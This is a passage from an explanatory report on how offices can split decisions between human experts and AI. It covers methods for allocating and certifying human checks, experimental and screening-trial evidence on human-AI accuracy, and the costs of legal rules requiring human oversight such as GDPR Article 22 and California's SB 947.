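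But using those experts' answers as the truth creates a different error. An AI that never erred would seem to be wrong on the 4% of files where the expert is wrong. If the AI errs on 2% of files and its errors are unrelated to hers, the two disagree on 5.8% of yes-or-no decisions. The office would measure the AI's error rate as 5.8% and the expert's as zero, and conclude that the AI is worse, though it makes half as many errors. If the AI learned from her past decisions and repeats her mistakes, the office would instead underestimate the AI's error rate, because it counts those shared mistakes as correct.

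The office could get a more accurate but more expensive standard by asking two experts and calling in a third when they disagree. If the experts' errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong on about 0.5% of files and the price is about $21 a file. The AI that errs on 2% of files would then appear to err on about 2.5%. If the experts tend to make the same mistakes, a third opinion helps much less.

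Some questions have no settled answer. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, used a survey in which the same people answered the same questions twice. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, people's agreement with their own earlier answers averaged 0.817, and an AI's predictions of their later answers scored 0.757. Perfect agreement is too strict a standard for the AI, because people themselves fell well short of it. Tan and colleagues, who treat human scores of scientific papers as the truth, found that their result held even when the scores came from a single noisy reviewer.

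### Learning where checks are most useful

An office with dozens of case types can't afford thousands of checks on each. Ye and colleagues study how to divide a fixed budget of human checks when nobody knows in advance where the AI is reliable. Their coordinator wants to estimate an average for each type of case, such as the share of AI answers that are wrong. The AI supplies a cheap prediction for every case, for example a risk score, and people supply the costly answer for a few. The estimate is

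λ × (average AI prediction over all cases) + average of (human answer − λ × AI prediction) over checked cases.

λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the AI's predictions. The second average corrects the AI's bias. If the AI's predictions closely track the human answers, this correction varies little from case to case and a few checks are enough. Ye and colleagues call the variance of the correction at the best λ the rectification difficulty, A. With n checks, the average squared error of the estimate is A/n.

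If the coordinator knew A for every type, it could use a rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 and make the number of checks proportional to

√(w × A / c),

where w is the importance of the type and c is the cost of a check. Suppose the benefits office has no useful risk scores and wants to estimate the AI's error rate on easy, medium and hard files, where the true rates are 1%, 10% and 30%. If the groups are equally important, the rule divides 300 checks into 35, 105 and 160. The result is as precise overall as 379 checks divided equally.

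The office can't apply the rule directly, because A depends on the error rates that it is trying to measure. The algorithm TRD-UCB (short for tuned rectification difficulty with an upper confidence bound) estimates A along the way:

1. People check a few cases of each type, three in the experiments.
2. The algorithm estimates λ and A for each type, then raises its estimate of A by a margin that is larger when there have been few checks.
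3. It computes w × (raised A) / (c × n²) for each type, which is roughly how much one more check would reduce the total error per dollar.
4. People check a case of the type with the highest value. The algorithm updates its estimates and repeats from step 3 until the budget runs out.

The margin keeps the algorithm from neglecting a type whose first few checks happened to look alike.

The paper proves a bound on regret, which is the expected total error minus the error of the ideal division. For a large enough budget B, regret is at most a constant times ln B / B². The ideal error shrinks only in proportion to 1/B, so as the budget grows, the extra error from starting without knowing A becomes a negligible part of the total. The proof assumes that answers stay within a known range and have some variation that the AI can't predict. It applies to a version of the algorithm with a wider margin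 than the version used in the experiments.

The test on real data used 68 survey questions, each with 651 to 2,058 respondents, and GPT-4.1-mini's predictions of their answers. TRD-UCB matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 4.5% fewer human answers, but the equal split did better when there were fewer than about 1,650 answers in total, or 24 per question. In a simulation with larger differences between questions, TRD-UCB needed up to 22.7% fewer answers.

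The algorithm was weak early on because a run of identical answers to yes-or-no questions made the variance look small, so it moved on while its estimate was still poor. An office that counts AI errors can face the same problem, because these errors are rare yes-or-no events. If the AI errs on 10% of medium files, the first three checks will find no error 73% of the time. An office with a small checking budget should therefore start by splitting its checks equally across groups, unless it already knows that the groups differ a lot in difficulty, importance or cost.

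### Certifying how much to automate

TRD-UCB improves the estimates but doesn't establish how many answers an office can release unchecked. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) addresses this question for systems in which one AI writes an answer and another scores it. If the score is too low, the first AI revises the answer. The coordinator chooses a passing score and a maximum number of rounds. The first answer to pass goes out without human review, and if none passes, an expert takes the case.

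The coordinator also sets the highest acceptable error rate among released answers, say 5%, and the highest acceptable chance of approving a rule that exceeds it, say 10%. The method then works as follows:

1. For each pilot case, the system picks one of the candidate passing scores at random and runs until an answer passes or the rounds run out.
2. An expert judges each answer that passes. The pilot ends after a fixed number of judgments.
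3. For each combination of passing score and round limit, the coordinator calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were 5%.
4. The coordinator approves a combination only if that probability is very small. The test is stricter than it would be for a single rule, because with many candidates a bad one is more likely to pass by luck.
5. Among the approved rules, the coordinator picks the one that automated the largest share of pilot cases. If no rule passes, experts take everything.

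With one candidate rule, 45 correct answers in a row would be enough for approval. With three passing scores and up to ten rounds, there are 30 candidates, and 88 correct answers in a row guarantee approval for a rule that uses all ten rounds.

When a system makes some errors, as most do, the number of judgments needed depends on the quality margin, the gap between the acceptable error rate and the true one. Cho and Sun prove that this number grows with 1/margin². In their simulation with a 10% error limit, a system with a five-point margin needed 600 judgments to have a 90% chance of reaching the desired level of automation, while one with a one-point margin needed 16,300. They also prove that no method can avoid this growth, however many times it runs the AI, because the AI's scores don't show whether an expert would accept its answers.

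They tested the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports. After ten rounds, 11% of the answers were still wrong, so releasing everything would have broken the 5% limit. The average share automated on 1,000 separate questions rose with the number of judgments:

| Expert judgments | Cost at $10 each | Average share automated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,000 | 2.5% |
| 2,000 | $20,000 | 11.5% |
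| 3,000 | $30,000 | 17.5% |
| 5,000 | $50,000 | 24.2% |

Every row used the same AI. The best rule released about 25% of answers, and 1.2% of those were wrong. With 1,000 judgments, the method approved this rule in only three of 30 trials and sent everything to experts in the other 27. With 5,000 judgments, it approved the rule in 29 trials. An office that automates little may therefore have a capable AI but too little evidence to show it.

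The pilot used so many judgments partly because it spread them over three passing scores. Based on the shares that each score released, at most about one judgment in eight concerned the strict rule that won. An office that already suspects which rule is best could test only that rule and pay for far fewer judgments.

A simpler approach, releasing an answer after several high scores in a row, failed in this test. Depending on the score required, it either exceeded the 5% limit or automated at most 1.3% of questions.

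On a harder set of questions, the strict rule had an error rate of about 1.5%, but with 800 judgments the method never approved it at the 5% limit. At a 10% limit, the method approved it in 22 of 30 trials.

The "expert judgments" in these tests came from the benchmark's answer key and a grading program, which the researchers corrected with help from AI. The results therefore don't show what happens when experts disagree or make mistakes. The guarantee is also that the AI meets an expert's standard, not that it matches the expert's accuracy, so a certified AI could still be less accurate than the person it replaces.

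### How often must the office measure again?

Cho and Sun's guarantee holds only while both AIs stay the same, and Ye and colleagues leave open how well their method works when the model changes. The office should therefore measure again whenever it replaces the model, it changes the instructions, or the mix of applications shifts. If vendors replace models every four months, the office will need to measure at least three times a year.

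Whether an office can afford this depends on how many cases it handles. If each released answer saves a $10 expert decision, the 5,000 judgments in the financial test pay for themselves after about 20,700 cases. An office with 1,000 cases a day would recover the cost in 21 working days. An office with 100 cases a day would need 207 working days, far more than the 80 or so in four months. The smaller office would do better to skip some new models or share the cost of testing with similar offices.

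For grant-or-refuse decisions, the office can keep a set of files with carefully established answers and run each new model on them at almost no cost. The expert's error rate probably changes slowly, so the office needn't measure it again for every model. It does have to replace old files as the benefit rules change. It also has to keep the set away from anyone who adjusts the AI, because otherwise the system may end up fitted to those particular files. Where the AI writes letters or reports, someone has to judge the new text each time the model changes.

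Checking live files alone may be too slow. The office would need 1,140 checks of the AI to tell a 2% error rate from the expert's 4%. At 20 random files a day, that would take 57 working days, or nearly three of the model's four months.

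## What have experiments and field trials found?

An office that measures its AI and its expert separately may still not know how accurate the expert will be once she sees the AI's answer. She may trust it too little, copy it too often or read less closely. Testing every possible plan on staff would take years. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) estimates one curve from a single experiment and uses it to predict the results of untested plans. The figures below come from the August 2026 version.

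### A curve that predicts how people will do

Suppose the AI gives each case a probability x that the right answer is "yes". The curve V(x) is the chance that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing x. If the coordinator automates the case instead, the AI's likelier answer stands, and it is right with probability

max(x, 1 − x).

This holds only if the AI's probabilities are calibrated, so that "yes" is right in 70% of the cases where the AI gives it a probability of 70%. An office can recalibrate an AI by checking its probabilities against cases with known answers. The coordinator should then send a case to a person if V(x) is at least max(x, 1 − x), and automate it otherwise.

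A person could always match the AI's accuracy by copying the answer it rates as more likely, so people are overruling the AI too often wherever V(x) is lower than max(x, 1 − x). The coordinator doesn't need to know whether the cause is overconfidence, distrust or haste, because V(x) already includes their effects. Economists call a quantity like this a sufficient statistic.

### Fact-checking with 3,501 people

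The researchers estimated V by asking people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The statements came from FEVEROUS, a public database whose annotators had labelled each one. About 65% of those used in the experiment were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without web access. Participants could search the web and had an on-screen link to a Google search. For each statement, they entered the probability that it was true and then saw the right answer.

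In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability. In September, 2,000 other people each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. The researchers recruited both groups through Prolific, an online panel, and aimed to match the US adult population in age, sex and ethnicity. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and stating more accurate probabilities raised their chance of winning another $20.

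In the first stage, participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% that the AI would have scored alone. The two averages are close because people did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of people who see it | Accuracy of the AI's likelier answer |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
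| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 65% | 67% | 65% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People did better when the AI's probability was between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, the coordinator would do better to automate.

The curve also indicates when people should see the AI's exact probabilities. Take two statements with probabilities of 24% and 81%. People who see these figures are right 76% of the time on average. If they saw only the average of the two, about 52%, they would be right about 63% of the time, or 13 percentage points less. For statements at 50% and 65%, the difference is only half a point, with 64.5% accuracy for the exact figures and 64% for their average. The curve is steep at the ends and almost flat in the middle, so seeing the AI's probability helps people most on the statements that the coordinator should automate anyway.

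Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance, but this wasn't enough to make showing the exact figure harmful. If precise advice made people much less careful, as Dell'Acqua suspected it did with the recruiters he studied, the curve could have a different shape and vaguer advice might work better.

### How the five policies performed

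Before the second stage, the researchers publicly registered an amendment, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), listing the policies they would test. The last column below averages participants' time over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases and show people the AI's probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
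| Automate confident cases and let people decide the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

Every prediction came within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best policy automated the high-confidence cases and beat full automation by 1.6 points. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. When people had to decide every case, seeing the probability raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points.

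The second policy looks like the better choice for a coordinator with little staff time. Compared with full automation, it prevented about 1.4 errors per 100 statements and took 27 minutes of human time, or roughly 19 minutes per error. The first policy took almost seven minutes more and prevented perhaps another 0.2 errors, or 33 minutes per extra error. Neither policy takes into account how much human time it uses. A coordinator who had to limit that time could start with the statements closest to 50%, where a person adds 12 points of accuracy, and work outwards until the time ran out. Ranking by the AI's uncertainty works here because people's accuracy hardly changes over the middle of the range. The melanoma example showed that this ranking can fail elsewhere, and an office could check whether it suits its own staff by estimating V for them.

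Some of the five predictions were easier to get right than others. Under the first policy, the AI decided more than half of the statements, and the researchers calculated its accuracy on those from its calibrated probabilities instead of measuring it. The prediction for people who saw the exact probability repeated the first-stage result. The rough-probability policy was a harder test, because it showed people figures that didn't match the AI's probability for each statement. The researchers predicted 73% accuracy at the lowest of the three figures and 79% at the highest, and participants scored 73% and 78%. A method that treats people's accuracy on each statement as fixed, as Raghu and colleagues' does, would have predicted 61% and 74%.

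The predictions weren't perfect. Chance alone would produce misses as large as these five together only about 1% of the time. The predictions missed partly because people who saw the exact probability were slightly less accurate in the second stage than in the first.

The coordinator could also ask people for their own probabilities first and let a computer combine them with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best such combination would be right 75.3% of the time, hardly more than the best of the five policies.

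### Why did people under-use the AI?

Participants more likely overruled the AI because they put too much faith in their own research than because they distrusted it. Statements they called certainly false were true 29% of the time, and statements they called certainly true were false 16% of the time.

To compare the two explanations, the researchers used the answers people gave without the AI to estimate how much their own information was worth. They then compared the way people combined that information with the AI's probability to the way an ideal statistician would. On a scale where 1 is the right weight for independent sources, participants gave the AI's probability a weight of 0.8 and their own information 1.6. Correcting only their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting only their neglect of the AI.

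This analysis is less certain than the accuracy results, because the researchers hadn't registered it in advance and had to assume that everyone combines information by the same rule. The pattern may not carry over to experts. In the earlier experiment with radiologists, the weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for the radiologists themselves, so distrust of the AI was the main problem. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. This explanation is still a guess, because it rests on only two experiments with very different tasks.

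Reduced effort explains little of the lost accuracy. People who saw the AI's probability spent 8% less time per statement, but this is estimated to have barely changed how often their own information pointed to the right answer. The exception was statements that the AI rated below 25%, where that share fell by 2.7 percentage points.

If people give the AI too little weight, the coordinator might be tempted to exaggerate its probabilities, for example by displaying 75% as 100%. If people took these figures at face value, the predicted accuracy would be 74.7%. Once they learned what the figures meant, accuracy would fall to an estimated 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for honest figures. Automating the cases where the AI is confident avoids the problem without misleading anyone.

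### Does the curve stay the same when the policy changes?

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, whatever policy produced it. This assumption can fail if the person and the AI have information in common.

In the extreme case, a person has all the information the AI has. If the AI's probability is 50% because the evidence is balanced, she can't tell whether the statement is true, and she is right half the time. But if the coordinator mixes equal numbers of statements that this information shows to be true and false, and displays 50% for all of them, she can tell which are which and is right every time. V(50%) would be 50% under the first policy and 100% under the second, so no single curve could predict both.

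Agarwal and colleagues report that the overlap in their experiment was small and that their predictions were still accurate. The correlation between the AI's probabilities and people's unaided probabilities was 0.20 on false statements and 0.13 on true ones. The policy without the AI was the most revealing test, because participants knew only the overall share of true statements. The method predicted 67.3% accuracy, while complete overlap would have implied 73.5%. Actual accuracy was 68.9%, much closer to the method's prediction. People probably did slightly better than predicted because statements on which the AI is confident are also slightly easier for people.

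The researchers also show that their best policy needs only a weaker assumption: that people do at least as well, on average, when they see the AI's exact probability as when they see a blend of several. The coordinator should still either show the exact probability or automate the decision. Overlap could therefore make the forecasts for other policies inaccurate without changing which policy is best.

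That is a good answer for this experiment, in which people could search the web and the AI couldn't. It would be weaker for a radiologist and an AI that examine the same image, because they share far more evidence and correlation neglect could make the exact probability harmful. An office whose experts and AI share that much evidence would need to run its own second-stage test before relying on the curve.

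### What happens with a better AI?

Because V describes people, the researchers could replace GPT-4o with a newer model without rerunning the experiment. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, give probabilities for 5,000 of the statements and applied the curve from the first stage.

| AI | Full automation | Best policy | Share sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no web access | 73.3% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
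| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web access | 80.4% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web access | 86.4% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With the newer model and web access, the best policy still sends about one statement in seven to people, but people's judgments add only about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 before. Most of these statements are near 33% or 69%, where people do barely better than the AI.

A negligible gain in accuracy may still be worthwhile, because people also do much less work. If each statement takes them about 44 seconds, as it did under the best policy in the second stage, preventing one error takes about 15 minutes of human time with GPT-4o and about 25 minutes with Sol. The time per prevented error rises by much less than the total benefit falls. Whether preventing an error is worth 25 minutes depends on how much harm the error would do.

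However, nobody has tested people alongside Sol, and the estimate may overstate their value. Participants' main advantage over GPT-4o was being able to look things up. If Sol has already searched the web and is still unsure, a person's search will probably turn up less, which would lower V on those statements. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous database labels. If that share held for all its apparent errors, Sol's real error rate would be about 5% instead of 14%, leaving people even less to correct. On the other hand, Sol often seems to round the probabilities it states, which makes them less useful for choosing which cases people should see.

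### Is the result typical?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of earlier experiments. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most research on generative AI. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on this scale. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The outcome depended heavily on which one that was. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the studies illustrate the difference:

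| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review works best on tasks that people do better than the AI, and there will be fewer of those as AI improves.

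These averages provide little evidence about dividing cases between people and AI, because in more than 95% of the systems a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but with so few results it could easily be due to chance. The fact-checking experiment showed a similar pattern. In its second stage, people who decided everything with the AI's help scored 72.3%, slightly below the AI alone, while dividing the statements between people and the AI scored higher than both.

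In *AutoAnalysis*, an update covering newer systems, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find studies of generative AI and extract the results. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results also included the AI working alone, and on those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. So the shortfall has persisted with generative AI, although so few studies measured the AI alone that they may not be representative.

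The update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, whereas division of labour had made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis. This is weak evidence for allocation over joint work, because the studies that divided the labour may have differed from the rest in other ways. The agents could also have misread papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each step.

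The experiments may underestimate what people could achieve with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Studies with feedback had somewhat better results, and the difference was largest when the AI also explained its answers. None of the studies varied feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the results. The fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement and still overruled the AI too often, which suggests that about half an hour of feedback isn't enough.

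### Swedish breast screening

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme, tested a similar rule. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

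Every mammogram therefore had at least one human reader, and the AI decided only whether to add a second. If about 90% of mammograms have one reader and 10% have two, 1,000 women need about 1,100 readings instead of 2,000. This 45% reduction is close to the trial's 44.2%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports the 44.2% and the figures for cancers found at screening. The other figures below come from the trial's final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026).

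| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They are the closest available measure of missed cancers, though some will have grown since the screening. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

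The trial was designed to show that the AI rule would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. The estimate is a 12% reduction, but plausible values range from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the reduction was not statistically significant, although AusDoc and others reported it as an established benefit.

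The gain in sensitivity comes mainly from the additional cancers found at screening. Screening with AI found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The panel leans towards a benefit because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, though two years of follow-up is too short to settle the question.

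MASAI is strong evidence that a screening programme can drop the second reading for most women without missing many more cancers. The AI group had both the risk score and the marks on the images, so the trial doesn't show which of them produced that group's extra detections.

Other studies had similar results. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. AI alone found 2% fewer, a difference small enough to count as no worse under the study's criteria. Even with AI alone, mammograms above a set risk score went to a conference of radiologists, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. In Germany, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 and the reading workload fell by a third, according to *Over-detection and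 over-surveillance in breast screening*. The German and Danish studies didn't assign women at random, so differences between the women or the clinics may explain part of the gains.

### Effort over months, pay and a binding budget

None of these studies tests the part of the theory in which reviewers gradually stop reading. The median participant in the first stage of the fact-checking experiment finished in 44 minutes. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their averages don't show how working with AI affects learning or skills in the long run. MASAI ran for almost 20 months, but its main results compare the two groups of women over the whole period, not how closely radiologists read at the start and end.

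None of them compared ways of paying reviewers, either. The fact-checkers all earned 35 cents per correct answer, and V might well differ at five cents or five dollars. Agarwal and colleagues leave the joint choice of pay and AI advice to future research. The claims about accuracy bonuses and sentinel tasks therefore still rest on theory, simulations and experiments with other kinds of bonus.

The coordinators in these studies also never ran out of money. The fact-checking policies sent a statement to a person whenever that person was expected to do even slightly better than the AI. MASAI's rule depended on the risk score, not on how many radiologists were available. Both studies measured how much human work a policy used, but neither made the coordinator choose which worthwhile checks to skip.

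An office with enough cases could test some of this by randomly assigning reviewers to different bonuses and daily workloads, and using sentinels to measure their catch rates every few months. It would need about 385 sentinels in each period to detect a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 40%, by the sample-size formula used earlier to compare the AI and the expert. If sentinels make up 5% of reviewed files, the office would need 7,700 reviews for each group it compares, or about 13 days' work at 600 files a day.

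## What does it cost to require that a person decide?

So far we have assumed that the coordinator may automate any case, but the law often restricts that choice. A statute may forbid decisions by AI alone or give people the right to appeal to a human. Even without a statute, a hospital may want a doctor to decide because it fears lawsuits, and an office may give its experts cases to decide so that they keep their skills.

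Some of these requirements call for a human decision and others only for human review, which costs less and may leave more or fewer errors than a human decision would.

### What the main rules require

| Rule | Where and when | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | EU, now | No fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person, with three exceptions |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | UK, under a 2025 act | Most such decisions are allowed, but people can contest them and ask for a human |
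| AI Act, Article 14 | EU, from December 2027 for most high-risk uses | Developers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them |
| SB 947 | California, from July 2027 | No firing or disciplining of workers by AI alone |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In all three cases, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. A benefits office could therefore decide every application automatically if national law allowed it, as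 long as applicants could reach a person afterwards.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court considered whether producing a credit score can count as an automated decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score but not an explanation of how it had weighted her data. It said that its clients made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the score played a determining role in the lender's decision. A German court had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted, a bank and an agency could avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by dividing the work. The applicant would then have no right to an explanation from the agency, and the bank generally couldn't give her one.

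That case involved two separate organisations, so it doesn't settle when review within a single office counts as human involvement. But it should worry an office whose reviewers accept nearly all of the AI's outputs. Careful reviewers also do this when the AI is rarely wrong, so the office would need other evidence that they read the files, such as how often they catch the errors in sentinel tasks.

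The UK has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*. The old rule covered only decisions with no human involvement, according to *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, guidance from the UK's privacy regulator, the ICO. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the test to "meaningful" human involvement, so adding a token reviewer no longer exempts a decision from the rules. But the rules are also looser, and organisations may now automate most decisions if they tell people and let them comment, contest the result and ask for a human. A stricter rule still applies to sensitive data such as health records, so a benefits office has less freedom to automate disability claims than many other claims.

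Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against trusting them too readily, override their output and stop them. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Another article requires the organisation using such a system to assign oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority. Neither article requires a person to look at every case, although two people must normally confirm a match made by remote biometric identification. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

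California's law is narrower but more specific about what the person must do. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision, using either the data behind that output or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the person can't corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the result.

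The law doesn't define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out. An employer could claim that the AI was only one of several factors, but has to prove this once someone shows that the employer used the AI. An earlier draft, described in a California Legislature analysis, required an independent human investigation whenever AI assisted the decision. The final version lets the reviewer check the output against the same data the AI used, so she may have little chance of noticing that the data were wrong or incomplete.

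Another California law, AB 1979, comes closer to requiring a human decision. It bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, though AI may still advise, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. None of these rules requires experts to decide without seeing the AI's answer, which is what "human decision" has meant in the benefits office.

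### When does a required minimum become the actual amount?

A mandate takes away some of the coordinator's options. If the coordinator had already found the plan with the fewest errors, losing options can't reduce that number further. The price of a mandate is therefore

errors under the best plan that obeys it − errors under the best plan without it.

This price is zero if the best plan already complies. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* helps to explain when it isn't. The model gives each person and each AI system a risk-adjusted cost:

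running cost + (weight on risk × risk).

The risks of using AI include unreliability, legal exposure and damage to the organisation's reputation. A hospital with strict regulators may therefore keep doctors in a role even if AI is cheaper to run and no rule requires a minimum level of human involvement.

Now suppose a rule does set a minimum share of human work, and every human option has a higher risk-adjusted cost than some AI option. As long as people do more than the minimum, the organisation can save money by moving another task to AI. It will keep doing so until people do only the share of work the rule requires.

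This conclusion requires that moving one task doesn't change the cost of another. This condition can fail if the people who remain get better with practice, or tire less when they have fewer cases. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* also assumes, as a modelling premise and not an established fact, that the cost of AI rises no faster with its capability than a worker's pay rises with skill.

The benefits office doesn't meet the condition yet. If an error costs $200, a hard case costs $60 in expected errors when the AI decides and $18 in wages and errors when the expert does. On an easy case, the AI costs $2 and the expert still costs $18. The office will therefore keep the expert for hard cases even if the law doesn't require it.

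That would change if the AI's error rates fell to a quarter of their present level in every group and reviewers still caught half of the errors. Review would then be more accurate than the expert on every kind of file, at half the price. Without a legal requirement, the office would use no expert decisions and would be left with 10 errors on its $3,000 budget. If the law required experts to decide at least 20% of cases, they would decide exactly 200, and the office would have 12 errors. The same rule adds no errors today, because the office's best plan already includes 200 expert decisions.

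### What mandates would cost the benefits office

The table shows the cost of several rules, using the current (invented) error rates and the $3,000 budget. Reviewers catch half of the AI's errors when the office pays $5 a file.

| Rule | How the office spends the $3,000 | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Best plan | 24 |
| Experts decide every hard case | Best plan | 24 |
| Experts decide at least 20% of cases | Best plan | 24 |
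| Experts decide at least 30% of cases | 150 hard and 150 medium cases | 28 |
| A person reviews every case | 1,000 short reviews | About 53 |
| Experts decide a random 30% of cases | 300 random cases | About 65 |
| Experts decide 300 of the easy cases | 300 easy cases | 85 |

Three of these rules require 300 expert decisions, but the number of errors ranges from 28 to 85 depending on which cases the experts get. The last rule is worse than full automation, which leaves 76, because the expert makes more errors than the AI on easy files. A legislature could order this by accident, for example by requiring a human decision for everyone who applies for a particular benefit without knowing that those files are simple.

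Spending the usual time on every case would cost $5,000. With $3,000, the office can pay for only three-fifths of that time per case. If the catch rate falls in proportion, as the table has it, reviewers would catch 30% of the errors instead of 50%. To match the best plan, they would have to catch 68% in the shorter time.

A larger budget wouldn't remove the problem. Reviewing every file for $5,000 leaves 38 errors, while an office free to spend the same amount as it liked could get down to 21. The review rule shifts money from hard cases, where an expert decision prevents many errors, to easy ones, where there are almost no errors to find.

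These prices are based on a coordinator who cares about every error as much as the public does. Suppose instead that a wrong decision costs the family $200 but costs the office only $20 in complaints and corrections. An expert decision on a hard case prevents 0.26 errors, which saves the office $5.20 for a $10 fee, so the office would rather automate. Requiring experts for hard cases would cost the office $4.80 a case, but the family would gain $52 on average. The requirement can therefore be very useful in an office that ignores the harm it does, although it would change nothing in a well-run one.

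The penalty also has to be large enough to deter employers from skipping corroboration. SB 947 sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If proper corroboration costs an employer $50, that penalty alone makes skipping it unprofitable only when the chance of being caught is above 10%. The required written notice should raise that chance because it gives the worker a contact and a specific claim to challenge. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, so an employer could lose far more than $500. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of its compliance costs and potential penalties.

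### Green's case against oversight rules

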